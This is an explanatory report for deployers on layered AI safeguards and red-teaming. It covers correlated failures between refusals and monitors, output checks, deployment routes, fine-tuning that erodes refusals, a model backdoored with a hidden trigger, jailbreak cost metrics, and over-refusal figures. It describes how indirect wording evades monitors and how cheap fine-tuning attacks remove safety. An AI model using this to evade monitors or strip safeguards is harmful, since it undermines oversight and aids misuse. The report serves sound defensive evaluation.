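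The stack also refused most of the harmless requests in testing. Of 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones, the unprotected model refused 8. When each safeguard was tested separately, 60 of the requests were refused with at least one of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that were not refused with any single safeguard. Two of the safeguards change what the model reads, and together they can trigger refusals that neither would cause alone. On a second set of 400 harmless requests that look harmful, the stack refused 398.

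These figures are weak evidence of how strong a production system is in 2026. Both models date from 2023 and are tiny by current standards, and each attack was a single message instead of a conversation. The results also differed a lot between the two models. Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests to Llama-2, too few to measure the correlations reliably. Strong systems are hard to measure for the same reason, since their layers almost never fail and testers have very few failures to compare. Commercial systems with several layers have also resisted attacks far better, as in FAR.AI's tests of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

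The warnings about method apply to production systems better than the numbers do. On both models, attacks on the six weaker safeguards together succeeded more often than separate tests predicted. Test results for a production system with much better layers could still be misleading if its developer tested each layer alone, used only one kind of attack, or left out the comparison with no safeguard.

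### Monitors that overlap with refusals

The model's trained refusals are also a layer of protection, and a classifier helps mainly when the model fails to refuse a harmful request. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured this with Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B and seven monitors. Four were classifiers applied to the request, and three used the model's activations. Each monitor had a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts.

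Karne took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and had a language model write versions that asked for the same thing with varying directness. Gemma answered 12 of the requests in their most direct form and 340 in their most indirect form. A request counted as answered if any of eight tries succeeded. The monitors also did worse on indirect wording. The table shows how many of the indirect requests three of the monitors caught.

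| Monitor | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Attention probe on the model's activations | 71% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |

The same formula gives the effect of this overlap. The model answered 53% of the indirect requests, and the attention probe missed 55%. If these failures had been independent, about 29% of the requests would have got past both. According to Karne's figures, the real share was 41%, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the failures.

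Both layers seem to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne tested this on one of the classifiers, Qwen3Guard, by computing the average difference between its activations for blunt and indirect versions of a request, then adding that difference to its activations for the indirect ones. The text stayed the same, but the classifier went from flagging 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered to flagging all of them.

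Adding a second monitor helped little. Karne looked at 344 requests that the model refused in their bluntest form but answered in a softer one. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153. The best pair missed 108, but its false alarms rose from 1% to 1.8%. gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when Karne loosened its threshold to a similar false-alarm rate. With false alarms held at 1%, the best pair in which either monitor could flag a request missed 163, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor in only one of 21 pairs, which missed 133.

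The limit on false alarms seems to matter more here than the overlap in what the monitors miss, though Karne concludes that they share a blind spot. Even if the best pair's misses had been independent, the pair would have missed about 149 requests, hardly fewer than the best monitor alone. Each monitor needed a stricter threshold to keep the pair's combined false alarms within the limit, which removed nearly all of the benefit of combining them.

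Training on a wider range of wording worked better. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each at three levels of explicitness. Qwen3Guard then caught 89% of new indirect harmful requests that the protected model would answer, up from 24%. But it also flagged 9.4% of harmless questions containing an alarming word, up from 0.4%. All seven monitors checked only the request, so the study didn't measure how much checking the answer would have added.

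### Checking the answer as well as the request

A check on the answer examines different text from the other layers, so its failures may overlap less with theirs. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their system marks the user's message as data, adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations and has the model review its own answer in a fresh context. They tried 300 harmful requests, once with fixed prompts and once with an attacking model that could make up to ten attempts at each. They also measured false refusals on 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

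| Model and setup | Attack success, fixed prompts | Attack success, ten attempts | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no safeguard | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen, safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, message marked as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen, layered system | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama, no safeguard | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama, safety reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
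| Llama, message marked as data | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama, layered system | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

Attacks succeeded least often against the layered system on both models, though its lead over the reminder on Llama could be due to chance. On Qwen, an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded on almost half of the requests. Most of the increase over the fixed test came from the extra attempts. In a smaller test of 100 requests, an attacker that never saw Qwen's replies defeated the layered system on 41, compared with 48 for an attacker that saw them.

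Most of the benefit came from checking the answer. With fixed prompts on Qwen, attacks succeeded 20.3% of the time when the message was marked as data, and 18.3% when the reminder was added. Adding the check on the answer cut this to 9.7%. The check also caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. Using it without the two input measures might therefore keep much of the protection with fewer false refusals, but Bayoumi and colleagues didn't test that setup.

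They argue that the two input measures add little to each other because both rely on the model following an instruction. As evidence, they report that 73% of the requests that got past one measure on Qwen also got past the other. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since 60% of all requests got past that other measure. The overlap also comes from separate attacks, so some of it may arise because certain requests are easier to get answered, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment.

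A badly arranged layer can remove protection. In an earlier version of the system, a classifier decided which requests looked risky, and only those received the extra safeguards. It wrongly cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. When one layer decides whether another runs, a harmful request can get through if either layer misses it. If each of two layers independently misses 10% of harmful requests, 19% get through under this arrangement, compared with 1% when both layers check every request. The two-stage classifiers described earlier carry the same risk.

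### Ask about the assembled system

A deployer should ask for attack results on the whole system, with every layer running in the order used in deployment. The results should include what kind of attacker was used and how many attempts it had, and testing several kinds of attack is much better than testing one. Running the same attacks with no safeguards, and with each layer removed in turn, would also show which layers help. False refusals should be tested the same way, because separate tests of each layer don't reliably predict the whole system's rate of either false refusals or successful attacks.

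If a developer can provide only a separate failure rate for each layer, multiplying those rates gives an optimistic estimate of how often the whole system fails. A safer assumption is that the system is about as strong as its strongest layer, provided that any layer can block a request on its own. Even this could overestimate the protection if the developer tested that layer against a weaker attacker than the product will face.

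The developer's results also no longer fully apply once a deployer adds its own block list, classifier or system prompt, because the combination is a new system. A deployer will probably gain more from a layer that examines something the existing ones don't, such as the model's answer, than from a second classifier that reads the same request. It should test the combination on both harmful and legitimate requests before relying on it.

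## Finding out which safeguards reach a given deployment

Test results for a whole system help a deployer only if the deployer's users will get the same system, and often they won't. A developer's own chat product usually has the most safeguards, and some of them don't carry over when another company builds on the same model. For example, a homework app that uses Claude through the API has only the system prompt its deployer writes, without the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product.

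The table lists the common routes from a model to its users, starting with the one where the developer keeps the most control. Individual contracts can differ.

| Route | Layers that remain | Who can change them | How to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | All of the developer's layers | The developer, at any time | Compare the version and setup in the published tests with the current ones |
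| Developer's API | Trained refusals and usually the developer's classifiers and log review, but not its app's system prompt or sign-up checks | The developer; the deployer writes the system prompt and can add layers | Ask for a written list of the layers that run for this account |
| Cloud platform | Trained refusals, plus classifiers from the developer, the platform or both | The developer, the platform and the deployer's own administrators | Inspect the filter settings and the filter results in the replies |
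| Fine-tuned version on a hosted service | Outer layers, if the service applies them to customised models; refusals may be weaker | Whoever supplies the training data can change the refusals; the service controls the rest | Run the same tests before and after fine-tuning |
| Downloaded weights | Only what training put into the model | Anyone with a copy | Test the model alone, then test whatever layers the deployer builds around it |

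### The developer's app and its API

Trained refusals are part of the model, so they are initially present however a deployer accesses it. The developer's other safeguards are separate software, and the developer decides which traffic they cover.

That separate software can provide much of a model's protection. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user got a notice. A deployer needs to know how that notice reaches its app; otherwise, a student could get a weaker answer to a chemistry question without knowing why.

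At launch, Fable 5 handed over most requests related to biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, so an ordinary biology question was a safe way to check whether the classifier was active on an account. The check became less reliable when Anthropic narrowed its biology safeguards. If a harmless question now gets a normal answer, the classifier may be missing, or it may have correctly judged the question harmless. Its cybersecurity safeguards have changed too. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users of version 5.1 could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. A written answer from the developer that names the model version and the date is better evidence than a test question.

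Published tests may also use a setup that ordinary users don't have. In Anthropic's launch tests on offensive cyber tasks, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. But the test system blocked flagged requests instead of handing them to Opus 4.8, and the tests included no attempts to evade the safeguards. In normal use, Opus 4.8, which is also a capable model, responds to flagged requests, so the outcome also depends on how safely it does so.

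### One model under two names

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and this is still true of the current versions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to all users, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the models' system card, describes the only difference as more permissive safeguards for Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

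The name "Mythos" can refer to versions with different safeguards. In June Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It also planned a version for selected biology researchers without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called this second version Mythos 5 in one passage and Fable 5 without certain safeguards in another. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, described Mythos 5 more loosely as the same model "without those safety classifiers". A customer who read only that could easily conclude that every classifier was off.

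An organisation with Mythos access should therefore ask which categories of safeguards are lifted for its account. The organisation also takes on work that Anthropic does for Fable users. If a hospital's research group and its patient chatbot share one account with the biology safeguards lifted, patients could reach a model that Anthropic approved for researchers. Separate accounts would avoid this, as long as the patient chatbot uses Fable.

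### Cloud platforms

When a deployer gets a model through a cloud platform, the platform company may run its own filters. Microsoft's content filter checks prompts and answers for all models that Azure sells directly, except audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. An app that shows users Whisper transcripts therefore gets no filtering at that step. A deployer that uses another seller's model on Azure should ask whether the filter covers it.

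The filter's optional parts include the classifiers for jailbreak attempts and for known text or code. The deployer can also change how severe content must be before the filter acts, although the filter never blocks content rated "safe". Two apps at the same company can therefore run the same model with quite different protection.

A deployer can't necessarily tell from the replies how strict the filter is. When every answer passes the filter, the standard response contains no moderation details, so it looks the same under a strict setting and a lenient one. The deployer has to look at the configuration and keep a record of who can edit it. The deployer also has to check every reply for the error described earlier, which appears when the filter didn't run. Microsoft monitors use of the service for abuse, but a deployer shouldn't count on that monitoring to stop a particular answer.

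A deployer can't assume that a cloud platform's filter replaces the developer's. Anthropic built Fable's new classifiers for cyberattacks and dangerous science, and none of Microsoft's four main filter categories targets those. A deployer worried about them needs to know whether the developer's classifiers still run when traffic goes through the cloud company. The timing of access can also differ. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after the June 2026 restriction, it started with its own platforms, and the cloud platforms were to follow.

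Log review also varies between customers on the same route. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers traffic on other companies' platforms as well as its own. But according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, eligible customers can use version 5.1 with no data retention until Anthropic releases its system for storing logs in the customer's own cloud. Until then, these customers get more privacy, but reviewers probably can't connect suspicious exchanges across their sessions. A deployer relying on log review needs to know who holds the logs, how long they are kept, and who reviews flagged exchanges.

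### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can damage the one layer that every route starts with, even when no one intends harm. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two models of the time on popular collections of harmless examples, then gave them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the answers for harmfulness, and the table shows the share of requests whose answer got the worst possible rating.

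| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct, with images | 0% | 18.8% |

Alpaca and Dolly are general sets of instructions and answers, and each model went through them only once. After training on Alpaca, Llama gave 53 seriously harmful answers out of 330, up from one. The researchers suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against it. Deliberate attacks did far more damage. One that used ten training examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of seriously harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%.

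Harmless fine-tuning accidentally weakened safeguards more in some categories than in others. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories afterward, so an average over all topics could hide a serious loss in the one that matters to a particular product. With Llama, training settings more aggressive than the official ones generally made the loss worse. A deployer that fine-tunes a homework tutor should start with the recommended settings and compare results by category before and after.

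Qi and colleagues also examined several countermeasures, none of which was sufficient:

- Checking the training data caught too little. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 harmful requests in one data set, and the check on its fine-tuning service flagged none of the examples. GPT-4 flagged all 100, but neither it nor the other tools flagged a different set that also removed most of the model's refusals. Such a check can't prevent the accidental losses either, since that data is harmless.
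- Adding examples of refusals helped but didn't restore the original behaviour. With 500 of them mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 19.7% instead of 31.8%, so more than half of the increase remained. With 1,000 it was 22.1%.
- Testing the finished model can miss deliberate tampering. One altered model gave seriously harmful answers to only 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when the prompt contained a hidden trigger.

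The last result matters most to a deployer that gets a fine-tuned model from someone else. A deployer that does its own fine-tuning on data it trusts is much less likely to end up with a hidden trigger, and it can learn more by testing the model before and after fine-tuning.

These models are long out of date, and OpenAI heard about the findings before publication and may have changed its service in response. But FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) found similar vulnerabilities in later models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of DeepSeek R1) and concluded that the safety of fine-tuning hadn't advanced along with the models' abilities. The same group's earlier work found that larger and more capable models can be even more vulnerable to some of these attacks. Newer models have since replaced the four in *Illusory Safety*, so a deployer should ask for results on the current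 service and model.

Fine-tuning a model doesn't change a classifier that runs outside it, so the classifier can still stop a harmful answer when the model's refusals have weakened. This protection depends on the service applying the classifier to customised models, so whether it does is the most important thing to ask about a fine-tuning service. If it doesn't, the deployer should add its own check on answers before they reach users.

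### Downloaded weights

Downloaded model weights don't include the developer's account checks, classifiers, rate limits or log review, which run separately on the developer's servers. In GovAI's classification, a download lacks both deployment-level safeguards (monitoring and access control) and keeps only what the developer did to the data and the model. Anyone with the weights can change that too, by fine-tuning the model or suppressing refusals inside it.

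Trained refusals alone can be very weak protection. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but that simple attacks through DeepSeek's own API succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

A deployer can rebuild many of the missing safeguards. It can run an open-weight classifier on prompts and answers, limit requests, check accounts and keep logs. Users can't remove these layers as long as they reach the model only through the app, but the deployer has to maintain them itself because no developer is patching them. The layers also don't affect other people who download the same model file. A safeguard meant to restrict those people has to be in the weights and survive attempts to change the weights.

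### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

One proposal is to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material, so that an attacker has to supply it. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal. O'Brien and colleagues, whose biology block list came up earlier, tested this proposal by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, using unfiltered data for one and filtered versions for the others.

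The strictest filter removed every document that the block list flagged, about 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a final training stage that emphasises high-quality text. A less strict version used a classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage, which cut the share removed there to about 5%. The researchers then measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous.

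This test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a harder version, in which the model never sees the options side by side and is scored on the probability it assigns to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and they had no apparent loss of knowledge outside biology.

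The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not weaken their resistance. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a later training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It did about as well as filtering before any tampering, but quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia text. This may be the study's most useful result for a company that wants to adapt an open-weight model to its own documents.

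Filtering can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. With the matching abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered them well. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A deployer that connects a filtered model to web search therefore restores some of the ability that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the extra danger may be limited, because anyone who can search with the model can also search without it. That argument is weaker for a model that can combine scattered findings better than its user can.

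For a closed model, this limit could be an advantage. A developer could keep hazardous biology information out of the model and attach a database of it only for trusted users, instead of relying on the model to identify who should get an answer.

It is less clear how far the results extend to stronger models. The ones in the study had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size. The experiment can't rule out that a much more capable model could work out some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn. The researchers also concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run many more. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain. Creating the WMDP data sets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins for the real material.

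Filtering also seems to work against only some harms. Other teams that filtered out toxic text found their models were sometimes easier to attack afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts. If they're right, filtering could help keep weapons knowledge out of an open model but would do little to prevent abusive replies in a children's app.

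A deployer can't tell from the weights what the developer filtered from the training data. When the study appeared in August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Without those details, a deployer is safer assuming that the model has the knowledge that filtering is meant to remove.

### Whether developers should release weights

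The main argument against releasing a capable model's weights is that the release can't be undone. A developer that finds a flaw in a hosted model can patch it, tighten a classifier, ban an account or switch the model off. Once the weights are published, it can fix only the copies it runs itself. This matters more as open models improve. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. If that gap holds, abilities that leading developers now restrict with classifiers could be available in downloadable models within a year.

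Supporters of open release can reply that closed models aren't as closed as they look. In Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), Peter Henderson, who worked on the 2023 fine-tuning study, noted that removing the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 took similar cost and effort, and argued that a closed model with a fine-tuning service has a risk profile closer to that of an open one. This is a fair point about how easily an attack can succeed, but not about what happens afterwards, because the company can close the fine-tuning service and still has the only copy of the weights.

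The stronger case for openness is that people can adapt and study the weights. Most organisations can't afford to train a capable model, but with open weights they can adapt one without anyone's permission. Outside researchers can also examine the model directly. The experiments on refusal directions, on monitors that overlap with refusals and on data filtering all depended on access that closed developers rarely give. Without open models, the public would know much less about why safeguards fail, including those on closed models.

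Independence from the model's developer also has practical value for deployers. Fable 5 became unavailable to everyone at once in June 2026. A company running downloaded weights wouldn't have lost access that way, and a developer can't change that company's classifiers overnight. Joseph Perla founded a company that routes requests between models, and Axios reports that its users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because Claude's safeguards intervened so often. With open weights, a deployer can set its own thresholds and keep its own logs.

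Much of the disagreement over open release is about which abilities are at stake. If a model adds little to what a person could already find or do, releasing it has clear benefits, and being unable to undo the release does little harm. If a model could substantially help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, waiting is the easier mistake to correct, because the developer can publish the weights later. Data filtering could let a developer release a model's general abilities without its most dangerous knowledge, but the evidence so far comes from small models and one subject.

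A deployer choosing among models that are already public decides who is responsible for every layer of safeguards around its own copy, but has little effect on what other people can do with the weights. A company without the staff to run and test those layers is probably better off with a hosted model.

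## Testing how hard the safeguards are to circumvent

A deployer that knows which safeguards reach its product still has to find out how much effort it takes to get past them. Testers have no common way to measure this. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, finds no agreed method for judging whether safeguards against biological misuse work or how they compare between models. Two competent teams can publish very different numbers for the same model, and a deployer can use those numbers only if it knows how the testers got them.

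### Planning an authorised test

Red teaming looks like a real attack in the developer's monitoring, so a deployer should get written permission before testing, both from the developer and from the cloud platform if it uses one. Without permission, the deployer could lose its account.

The team then decides which harm it is worried about and who would try to cause it. For the homework app, this might be a student who wants sexual content and will spend ten minutes trying tricks from a forum. A test designed around that student shows almost nothing about whether the safeguards would stop a chemist with a budget, though this product may not need that test. The team also has to define failure in advance. One explicit reply may count as failure in a homework app, while for chemical weapons the threshold might be a universal jailbreak.

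Next, the team specifies the exact system to test, including the model version, route, system prompt, filters and settings. Even settings that seem unrelated to safety can matter. Timm and colleagues, who ran FAR.AI's comparison in July 2026, note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. The FAR.AI team tested Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning levels, so a deployer that turns reasoning down to save money may have a system that is easier to jailbreak than the published results suggest.

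Choosing test requests is hard because users can hide a harmful aim. Someone planning to rob a bank can ask for its opening hours without mentioning the robbery, and the model would be right to answer. FAR.AI's team therefore wrote two sets of 180 requests, each divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The first set contains requests with an obviously harmful aim, and the second contains technical requests that would be harmful whatever the user's stated reason. Two outside experts rated each request in the second set. They partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones.

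The team also sent the requests without any jailbreak, and the models refused almost all of them. Every test needs this baseline, because a jailbreak hasn't circumvented a safeguard if the model also answers the request when asked directly.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test sends the same prompts to every system. It is cheap and repeatable, which makes it useful for comparing models or checking whether an update changed anything. But it can make safeguards look stronger than they are. An old prompt may fail only because developers have patched its exact wording, while a new variation on the same idea still works. Developers can also train on published prompts, deliberately or not. Scale Labs made 500 of the 1,010 prompts in its FORTRESS test public. Gray Swan, which runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on new models, keeps its benchmark prompts private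 so that they stay out of training data.

The bigger problem is that a fixed test doesn't adapt to refusals the way a real attacker does. In Karne's study of monitors, indirect wording got answers to more than half of the harmful requests. A fixed test that used only the bluntest wording would have measured a failure rate below 2%.

FAR.AI's test uses a fixed set of new prompts, which the team built by combining 67 techniques in ways that developers were unlikely to have seen. The team left out adaptive attacks because running them on every request would have cost too much, although Timm and colleagues consider them particularly effective against the best-defended models. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute introduced an automated adaptive attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the strongest defences of the time.

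The result of an adaptive test depends on who the attackers are, which makes it hard to reproduce. Testers should therefore report how many people took part, how skilled they were, how long they worked and what feedback they got. Immediate feedback, as in Anthropic's public challenge, makes an attack easier. Fixed tests are best for noticing changes, and adaptive tests are best for deciding whether the protection is good enough.

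### Grading the answers

Early graders often counted an attack as successful whenever the model didn't refuse. But a response that isn't a refusal can still be vague, wrong or irrelevant. StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, also scored how specific and convincing an answer was, and it showed that some jailbreaks with high success rates mostly produced useless text.

FAR.AI counted an attack as successful only if it satisfied all three of its automated graders. They assessed how fully the answer complied, whether it addressed the original request, and how many items it contained from a list of harmful details drawn up for that request. Five members of the red team labelled 600 attempts by hand to check the graders. The graders counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

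Missing that many successes makes models look safer than they are. If the graders missed 23.6% of every jailbreak's successes, one that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below FAR.AI's 75% cut-off for a universal jailbreak. The published counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore probably too low.

Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models. Their evidence on missed successes comes only from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the graders missed successes at similar rates. The labelled sample also included 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none of those had actually succeeded, so the miss rate for these two models is unknown. The gap between the models is so large that missed successes probably don't change the ranking.

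False alarms matter more for a strong system. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, a test with 1,000 attempts will report about 20 successes even if there were none. A published success rate of 1% or 2% is therefore weak evidence of a real weakness until people have read the answers. People also make mistakes: in a blind second review of the 84 answers on which the graders and the original human labels disagreed, FAR.AI's reviewers overturned 18 of the human labels.

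None of these checks established whether the answers were correct. That requires a specialist in the subject, and so does judging how serious a particular jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreak severity.

### What each measure hides

| Measure | Useful for | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Comparing systems under the same attack | What happens when someone keeps trying |
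| Success within k attempts | Estimating the risk from a persistent user | How much each attempt costs |
| Time to find a universal jailbreak | Judging how much a defence slows down experts | The testers' skill, tools and luck |
| Cost to find a universal jailbreak | Comparing very different attacks in one unit | Labour, and the price of using the model |

A low success rate per attempt can be misleading. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

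1 − (1 − p)^k

Gray Swan measured a 1.4% success rate for attacks seeking help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra. For 50 attempts, the formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51%, that at least one succeeds. The table shows the same calculation for other rates and numbers of attempts.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 26% |
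| 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 76% |
| 5.7% | 44% | 95% | more than 99% |

Assuming that attempts are independent can make the estimated success rate too high or too low. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests, of which 93 never succeed and seven succeed 20% of the time. The average success rate is 1.4% per attempt, which would imply 51% after 50 attempts if attempts were independent. But an attacker who tried each request 50 times would almost certainly get answers to all seven and none of the others, a success rate of 7%. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do much better than 51%. A deployer that cares about persistent users should ask for a measured success rate within k attempts rather than calculate it from the rate per attempt.

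The word "attempt" also needs a definition. Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests include attacks that run over several messages, but in one set of totals from its contests, each message counts as an attempt. *Risk Under Pressure* argues that a fixed limit on attempts allows very different amounts of effort, because the computing needed for different attacks can vary by orders of magnitude. The paper proposes measuring the total number of arithmetic operations an attack uses. This makes automated attacks easier to compare, but it leaves out the time of a human expert.

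The time it takes to find a universal jailbreak measures the expert's effort, but the figure often comes from a single success by one team. The team may also have become more skilled since its last test, in which case comparing the two times understates how much the defence improved. If the team gives up before finding a jailbreak, it should report the time spent as a minimum, for example "more than 50 hours".

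The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends heavily on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its results, gives $24 as the price of a universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. It doesn't explain the calculation, but the full report defines average cost as total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker who needs only one can't spread the cost over dozens, so the report also estimates the cost for someone who tries each candidate on eight requests, discards the weak ones and confirms the rest on about a hundred. That estimate is $206, allowing for the fact that many successful jailbreaks are near-copies of each other. For an attacker who skips the eight-request check, it is $954.

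All three prices cover only what the attacker pays to query the model, not wages or the cost of building the tools. They also rise with the model's price, so if two models are equally robust, the one that is cheaper to query looks weaker.

### What a clean result can establish

If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. A common way to set an upper limit is to find the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

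(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If 300 attempts to circumvent a safeguard all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which approximates the 95% upper confidence limit as 3 divided by the number of attempts. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, a team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Sending 30 requests ten times each doesn't count as 300 independent attempts, because the repeats are likely to fail or succeed together.

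FAR.AI's estimate for its strongest models relies on the same rule. None of 1,000 random combinations was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the true share could be as high as 0.3%. The 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so there could be some 300,000 universal jailbreaks, many of them near-copies. From this limit, FAR.AI calculated that finding one by random search would probably cost at least $14,200. Grok 4.5 has the same figure for biology, where the random search also found nothing. The $14,200 therefore reflects the size of the test and can't be used to rank systems against which the search found nothing.

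Small differences between systems need the same caution. Gray Swan's rates for chemical misuse are 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol. If both systems had the same true rate and each faced 1,000 independent attempts, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in seven.

### What the current comparisons found

FAR.AI's comparison is the most detailed public one, and it reports average costs of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its headline gap of more than a hundredfold compares average spending on Grok with a more elaborate estimate for the two strong models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Applying the elaborate method to all four models puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. The ranking stays the same, with the strong models at least 69 to 139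 times as expensive to break as Grok and 24 to 46 times as expensive as Gemini.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also states that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. The full report contradicts this, since neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The expert had found ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. A deployer that upgrades could therefore gain protection against one harm and lose it against another.

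FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered use of the 67 techniques, alone or combined, can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Every developer could meet the standard with defences that competitors already use, such as monitoring the model's reasoning and filtering both prompts and answers. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, so failing it is much more informative than passing, which proves little. A deployer can reasonably ask a developer whose model fails why it hasn't adopted the defences its competitors use.

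Gray Swan's tracker covers newer models. In November 2026 it reported these chances of a successful attack within one attempt:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

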